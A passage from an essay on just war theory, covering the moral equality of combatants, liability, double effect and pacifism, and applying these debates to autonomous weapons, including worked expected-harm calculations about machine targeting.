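In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer treats the decision to go to war separately from how people fight it. A state can start a war unjustly while its soldiers fight "in strict accordance with the rules". Soldiers on both sides have "an equal right to kill" each other, and neither side may attack civilians.

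Walzer argues that soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they "pose a danger to other people". Civilians keep this right because they are innocent, which in this tradition means harmless rather than blameless. A frightened conscript may therefore be attacked, but a newspaper owner who called for the war may not. Even Walzer's "naked soldier", such as the German at Anzio, remains a legitimate target.

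McMahan points out elsewhere that the principle is only that fighting for an unjust cause is not in itself a reason to think a soldier acts wrongly. Someone who accepts it can still condemn a soldier who kills out of hatred.

An equal right to kill is also practical. A soldier can know whom he may shoot without settling who was right about a border dispute. Since almost every army believes in its own cause, almost all would claim any extra permissions the law gave to the just side.

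Walzer knew that self-defence doesn't usually work this way. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for his gun is guilty of murder and can't plead self-defence. An invading army also has no right to be where it is, so Walzer needs to explain why its soldiers differ from the robber. His first reason is that states raise their armies through coercion and persuasion, so for the soldiers "their war is not their crime". His second is that war, unlike robbery, has rules.

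### McMahan's reply

McMahan answers that coercion and deception can at most excuse an invader. An excuse frees someone from blame but doesn't make the act permissible. If gangsters threaten to kill a man's family unless he shoots a guard, we may decide not to punish him, but he has still wronged the guard, who was entitled to defend himself.

Having rules doesn't make an activity permissible either. McMahan repeats a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother was travelling on a Chinese river in the 1930s when bandits held up her boat. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they robbed her of one ring and let her choose whether it would be her engagement ring or her wedding ring.

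Surprise attacks raise another problem for Walzer's view. Suppose an army invades a peaceful neighbour whose soldiers are asleep in their barracks and have no plans for war. These soldiers pose no danger, so by Walzer's test the invaders may not kill them. But if the invaders wake them first and the soldiers reach for their rifles, they become dangerous, and the invaders would gain a right to kill them by making them defend themselves.

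McMahan also argues that soldiers without a just cause can almost never satisfy proportionality. An attack's military advantage is its contribution to victory, but nobody can weigh deaths against victory without knowing what the victory is worth. In a simplified version, let *p* be how much an attack raises the chance of winning, *V* the number of lives that victory would save, and *h* the number of people the attack kills who are not liable to be killed:

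value of the attack = p × V − h

An attack would kill three civilians and raise the chance of victory by one percentage point. If victory would save 1,000 people from massacre, the attack's expected value in lives saved is 0.01 × 1,000 − 3 = 7. For the army carrying out the massacre, victory would lead to 1,000 deaths, so an attack with the same effects has a value of −10 − 3 = −13. This value falls further as the attack does more to help that army win. McMahan asks how a Nazi soldier could have weighed the harm he caused against a Nazi victory without assigning that victory a value.

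The formula leaves out the restriction that only the goods that belong to a just cause count in favour of an attack. A state can't, for example, count the economic growth it expects after winning. As Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), just war theory can forbid a war that lacks a just cause even if that war would have the best overall outcome.

Most people think that soldiers may kill ten attackers to save one comrade. Counting only the lives at stake on the battlefield, and counting them equally, would forbid this, so it is a doubtful way to avoid the problem.

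McMahan allows an exception when the soldiers on the just side are about to commit a serious wrong. His later book *Killing in War* (2009), as quoted in a Mises Institute review, gives the example of the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities. The Allies had a just cause, but the crews who set out to kill civilians made themselves liable to attack, and German gunners could permissibly shoot at them.

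McMahan thinks a soldier's duty to obey has limits, even in an army his country needs. He accepts that people sometimes have to carry out decisions they disagree with, because courts and armies couldn't otherwise function. But while a prison officer may have to enforce an unjust law, he may not execute a prisoner he knows to be innocent, and McMahan thinks soldiers who defend their country against an invasion are innocent in the same sense.

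I think McMahan is right about what an invader's soldiers owe to the people they invade, but this doesn't mean that the law should change. McMahan himself thinks the law can go on treating both sides alike even if their soldiers are not morally equal. An invader who shoots a defending soldier can therefore act lawfully and still do wrong.

### How responsible must a soldier be?

Lazar argues that McMahan has no good answer to how much responsibility makes a person liable to be killed. In his early work, McMahan held that only people who are to blame for an unjustified threat are liable. Many soldiers on an unjust side aren't to blame, so on that view a just army could hardly fight them. In *Killing in War*, he accepts that slight responsibility can be enough.

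Lazar replies that many civilians are slightly responsible too. They pay taxes, vote for the government and supply the army, and a maths teacher may teach skills that a pupil later uses as a gunner. Many soldiers do little more than this. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of over 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft, so most of the crew cook, repair things or otherwise help others to fight.

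Some invented numbers show the dilemma. Suppose we could score everyone on the unjust side from 0 to 10 for their responsibility:

| Group | Score of 6 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 soldiers | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 1,000 civilians | 50 | 450 | 500 |

If a score of 5 is enough for liability, only 40 of the soldiers are liable. Their opponents can't tell these 40 from the other 60, so six in every ten soldiers they shot would have a right not to be killed. The opponents would have to stop fighting, which leads to pacifism in practice. If a score of 1 is enough, all 100 soldiers are liable, but so are 500 civilians, which leads to total war.

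McMahan tries to avoid both results. He says that an "overwhelming majority" of soldiers on an unjust side are at least somewhat to blame, so their opponents may presume that all of them are. He also says that most civilians bear so little responsibility that killing them would be disproportionate, and that killing them almost never helps to stop the threat.

Lazar doubts that so many soldiers are to blame. A nineteen-year-old has to judge a war from what his government tells him, and the government may be hiding the relevant facts. He may also have no real choice. Iraqi conscripts, for example, faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf Wars. And if nearly everyone believes Walzer's doctrine, the soldier's training has taught him that the justice of the war is not his concern, so it is hard to call him negligent for not investigating it.

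The claim that killing civilians is ineffective protects them only weakly. It would not protect a weapons designer if killing him at home delayed a new missile by a year.

Another possible justification is that a just army may sometimes kill people who are not liable to be killed, because the alternative is much worse. Their rights are then overridden, but not lost. In a passage quoted in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, McMahan accepts that this can justify some wars "in rare circumstances". Lazar notes in *A Reply to McMahan* that until recently McMahan had reserved such exceptions for unusual catastrophes, which most justified wars don't aim to prevent. Philosophers have since given this kind of justification a larger role, Lazar (2016) says in *Notes to War*. It describes the deceived conscript's death more accurately, because he is killed for other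 people's benefit and not because he has done anything to lose his rights. But it also makes his protection depend on how much good his death would do.

The dilemma is a serious problem for McMahan's account of whom a just army may kill, but it doesn't restore Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. Even if we doubt that a defender may shoot a deceived invader, it doesn't follow that the invader may shoot the defender.

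### Civilian deaths and double effect

Even a just army kills people who aren't liable on anyone's account, such as children who live near a weapons factory. The usual defence of such deaths is the doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect under four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
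3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The doctrine can permit a pilot on the just side to bomb a weapons factory, even if the pilot knows that the blast will kill 50 people in the houses next door. It never permits a second pilot on the same side to bomb similar houses in order to kill 50 people and frighten their government into surrendering. The second pilot's plan would fail if the houses turned out to be empty, whereas the first pilot would be relieved.

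Walzer thought this too lenient, since an army could meet the conditions without making any effort to spare civilians. He added that soldiers must try to reduce the civilian deaths they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. This requirement favours machines, because an army can send one closer to the factory, where it can aim better, without risking a pilot.

The main difficulty is saying what a person intends. The second pilot might claim that he needs the people only to seem dead until their government surrenders, and that he would be glad if they turned out to be alive. If we accept this, the doctrine forbids almost nothing. The natural reply is that blowing people up is too close to killing them for anyone to intend one without the other. But then the doctrine's defenders have to explain how close is too close, and why the first pilot's blast is not just as close to his victims' deaths.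 Philosophers have proposed many tests, but none is generally accepted.

It is also unclear why intentions should matter to whether an act is permissible. McMahan discusses a medic who treats a wounded soldier on the unjust side solely to send him back to fight. He thinks it is still permissible to treat the man, though the medic's aim may make him partly responsible for what the soldier does next. If bombing works the same way, a general deciding whether to attack the factory should ask how many people will die and whether production can be stopped another way. The pilot's hopes would affect our opinion of the pilot but not the general's decision.

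An autonomous weapon has no intentions of this kind, but its engineers can check whether it counts civilian deaths for or against an attack. They could give it a choice between two identical factories, one beside empty houses and the other beside occupied ones. A machine that uses the value *w* = 2 from the bridge will choose the factory beside the empty houses, while one that learned a negative *w* from bad records will choose the other.

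### Absolute and contingent pacifism

Absolute pacifists hold that killing in war is wrong in every possible circumstance, usually because they think nobody can lose the right not to be killed. The best objection is that their view abandons people whom only force can save. If gunmen were shooting the children in a school one by one, and a patrol outside could stop them only by killing them, an absolute pacifist would have to say that the patrol should not shoot.

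Pacifists answer that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a killing. Most people accept this in the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor. Pacifists add that people can resist an army without killing, for example by going on strike or refusing to obey an occupier.

The comparison with the surgeon is weak because the gunmen are endangering the children, whereas the visitor has done nothing to endanger the patients. Labor strikes can hurt an occupier who needs the population's work, but they can't protect the children in the school. Absolute pacifism is consistent, but accepting it requires believing that a gunman keeps his full right to life while he is shooting a child.

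Contingent pacifists don't have to believe this. They agree that the patrol may shoot and that a war could in principle be just, but they deny that any actual modern war meets the conditions. One argument for this view is that, under Lazar's high bar for liability, armies can't avoid killing soldiers who aren't liable. Another is that modern weapons kill too many civilians. Lazar is not a pacifist, but he warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "the justified war might well be a chimera".

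Critics object that refusing to fight also gets innocent people killed. If a country didn't resist an invader bent on genocide, its soldiers wouldn't kill any deceived conscripts, but its own people would die.

A contingent pacifist can reply that nearly every government describes its war as a fight against such an enemy, and that citizens are bad at telling when this is true. McMahan is not a pacifist either, but his views lend this reply some support. He thinks most soldiers in history have probably fought for an unjust cause, and that people mistake unjust wars for just ones more often than the reverse. Suppose 100 wars look just to the citizens who have to fight them, but only 20 are. Citizens will be wrong 80 times if they fight in all of these wars, but only 20 times if they always refuse.

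This is a good reason to distrust governments that want a war. It is a weaker reason never to fight, because one of the 20 refusals might allow a genocide that kills more people than many of the unjust wars together. Citizens can also sometimes tell that their case is one of the 20, for example when an invading army is already killing their neighbours.

### What each view means for a killing machine

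In Walzer's view, a machine that follows the rules of war may fight for either side. Arkin's ethical governor fits this view well, because it checks how the machine carries out an attack and has no rule about whether the war is just. Walzer would condemn the state that started an unjust war, but not the officer who launched such a machine on its behalf.

McMahan holds that sending the machine is wrong whenever its side has no just cause, however well the machine selects targets. In an earlier example, soldiers made 5 wrongful attacks in every 100 and machines made 2. If their side is fighting an unjust war, McMahan would count nearly all 100 as wrongful for both soldiers and machines, because the enemy soldiers they kill have done nothing to lose their rights. Sparing civilians would still matter, but it would prevent only some of the wrongful deaths.

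McMahan hopes that soldiers who understand this will refuse to fight in unjust wars and so make it harder for governments to wage them. Machines would weaken that check, since a government with enough of them needs the cooperation of far fewer people. Engineers could write a rule that the machine may attack only in a just war, but the government would tell the machine whether the war was just. Training it on soldiers' decisions at the front would not help either, because those decisions exclude the choices of soldiers who refused to go.

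Machines would also change whom the defenders may attack. If an invading army consisted entirely of machines, the defenders could destroy them without killing anyone. If that didn't stop the invasion, then under McMahan's theory the defenders could attack the people responsible for it, who might include civilian engineers. An engineer who trained the weapons contributes more to the threat than a ship's cook does, so it would be hard to say that the cook is liable to attack and the engineer isn't.

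To an absolute pacifist, using a machine to kill can at most be less wrong than sending soldiers. If an army is going to attack a village anyway, she can still hope that it sends the machine that will kill one villager rather than the soldiers who will kill ten. She can hope for this without approving of the attack.

Contingent pacifists have more reason to care about the technology, because their view depends on what wars are like. If machines could stop an invasion while killing hardly anyone who wasn't liable, a war might meet the conditions. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2022) argues that states could even use these weapons as an alternative to war. A contingent pacifist will want to know whether governments with more ways of using force would fight less, and why the machines have to kill at all.

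### Kill, disable or capture?

Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that the machines will have all the strengths Arkin hopes for, but argues that these strengths are reasons not to let them kill:

1. It is wrong to kill if a less harmful method would work as well.
2. To win, an army has to put enemy soldiers out of action, which doesn't require killing them.
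3. A machine that aims very well and has no life to protect can put them out of action by wounding them.
4. So armies should not build autonomous weapons to kill.

A soldier who aims at an enemy's leg may miss and be shot, so he has a good reason to aim at the chest. A machine risks only being destroyed. It can move closer, wait for a clear shot and hit the man in the knee. This is a horrible injury, but the man will probably survive if someone treats him soon. The army should accept some damage to its property to spare a life, just as the owner of the vase accepts a bruise.

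Wood thinks the case is even stronger when the enemy are insurgents. If a state treats them as criminals, it should try to arrest them, as police would try to arrest gangsters in a mafia hideout. He cites Paul Kahn's broader argument that an army which fights without risk to itself is no longer really at war and should act as police do.

Wood also thinks lethal machines would probably be illegal. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". A report commissioned by the Red Cross proposed that this ban should cover any weapon that kills more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field or more than 5 per cent of those who reach hospital. A machine that reliably hit people in the head would kill far more than 25 per cent of them in the field.

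This legal argument is less certain than the moral one. The percentages were only a proposal, and Wood agrees that the treaties don't require soldiers to aim at less lethal parts of the body. He has to treat the machine's aim as part of the weapon, but a rifle doesn't become illegal when a better marksman uses it. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* is more permissive about states defending themselves. It finds no legal grounds to rule out autonomous weapons in advance, and says their legality generally depends on how people programmed them and when they activated them.

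The most important reply to Wood is that a machine with no life of its own may still be defending other people. McMahan describes a justified war as one in which people together exercise their right to defend themselves and one another. The soldiers and villagers behind the machine have that right, and a wounded man may still be able to shoot them.

Suppose a gunman is running towards a shelter and will kill five people on average if he gets there. A shot at his legs stops him 80 per cent of the time and has a 15 per cent chance of killing him. A shot at his chest stops him 98 per cent of the time and has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. The expected number of deaths, including his own, is:

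legs: 0.20 × 5 + 0.15 = 1.15

chest: 0.02 × 5 + 0.80 = 0.90

The machine should aim at his chest, even if his life counts as much as theirs. If he would kill only three people, the totals are 0.75 for the legs and 0.86 for the chest, so the right target depends on how much his life should count. It should count for less if he is a willing murderer than if he is a deceived conscript, but the machine is unlikely to be able to distinguish the two. If nobody is in the shelter, aiming at his legs is better, because only the machine is in danger.

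Wood accepts much of this. In his view, police may kill a criminal to save bystanders, but not if another method would work equally well. He concedes that if lethal machines fought better, necessity might not rule them out, though he thinks a state must show that they do before using them. Where killing seems to be the only option, he proposes that the machine ask a person for permission.

That would work for a slow siege with a reliable radio link, but not if the gunman were two seconds from the door or the enemy were jamming the signal. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

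The drone that apparently picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia couldn't have aimed at a knee, because it attacked by exploding. Wood's argument fits a robotic marksman much better than the small, cheap drones that armies are building. Armies probably don't yet have a machine that can reliably wound or capture people, so for now they can argue that they have no alternative. An army couldn't argue this if it was able to build such a machine but chose the exploding drone because it was cheaper.

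Whether killing is justified depends on timing as well as technology. McMahan thinks that soldiers on an unjust side remain legitimate targets while asleep, because they are taking part in an attack that will continue when they wake. A machine outside their barracks could therefore be defending the people they would attack the next day. But it could also join other machines in surrounding the building, wake the soldiers and order them to surrender. To justify killing them in their beds, the army would have to show that waiting would put someone's life at risk, and the risk of losing a few machines would rarely be enough.
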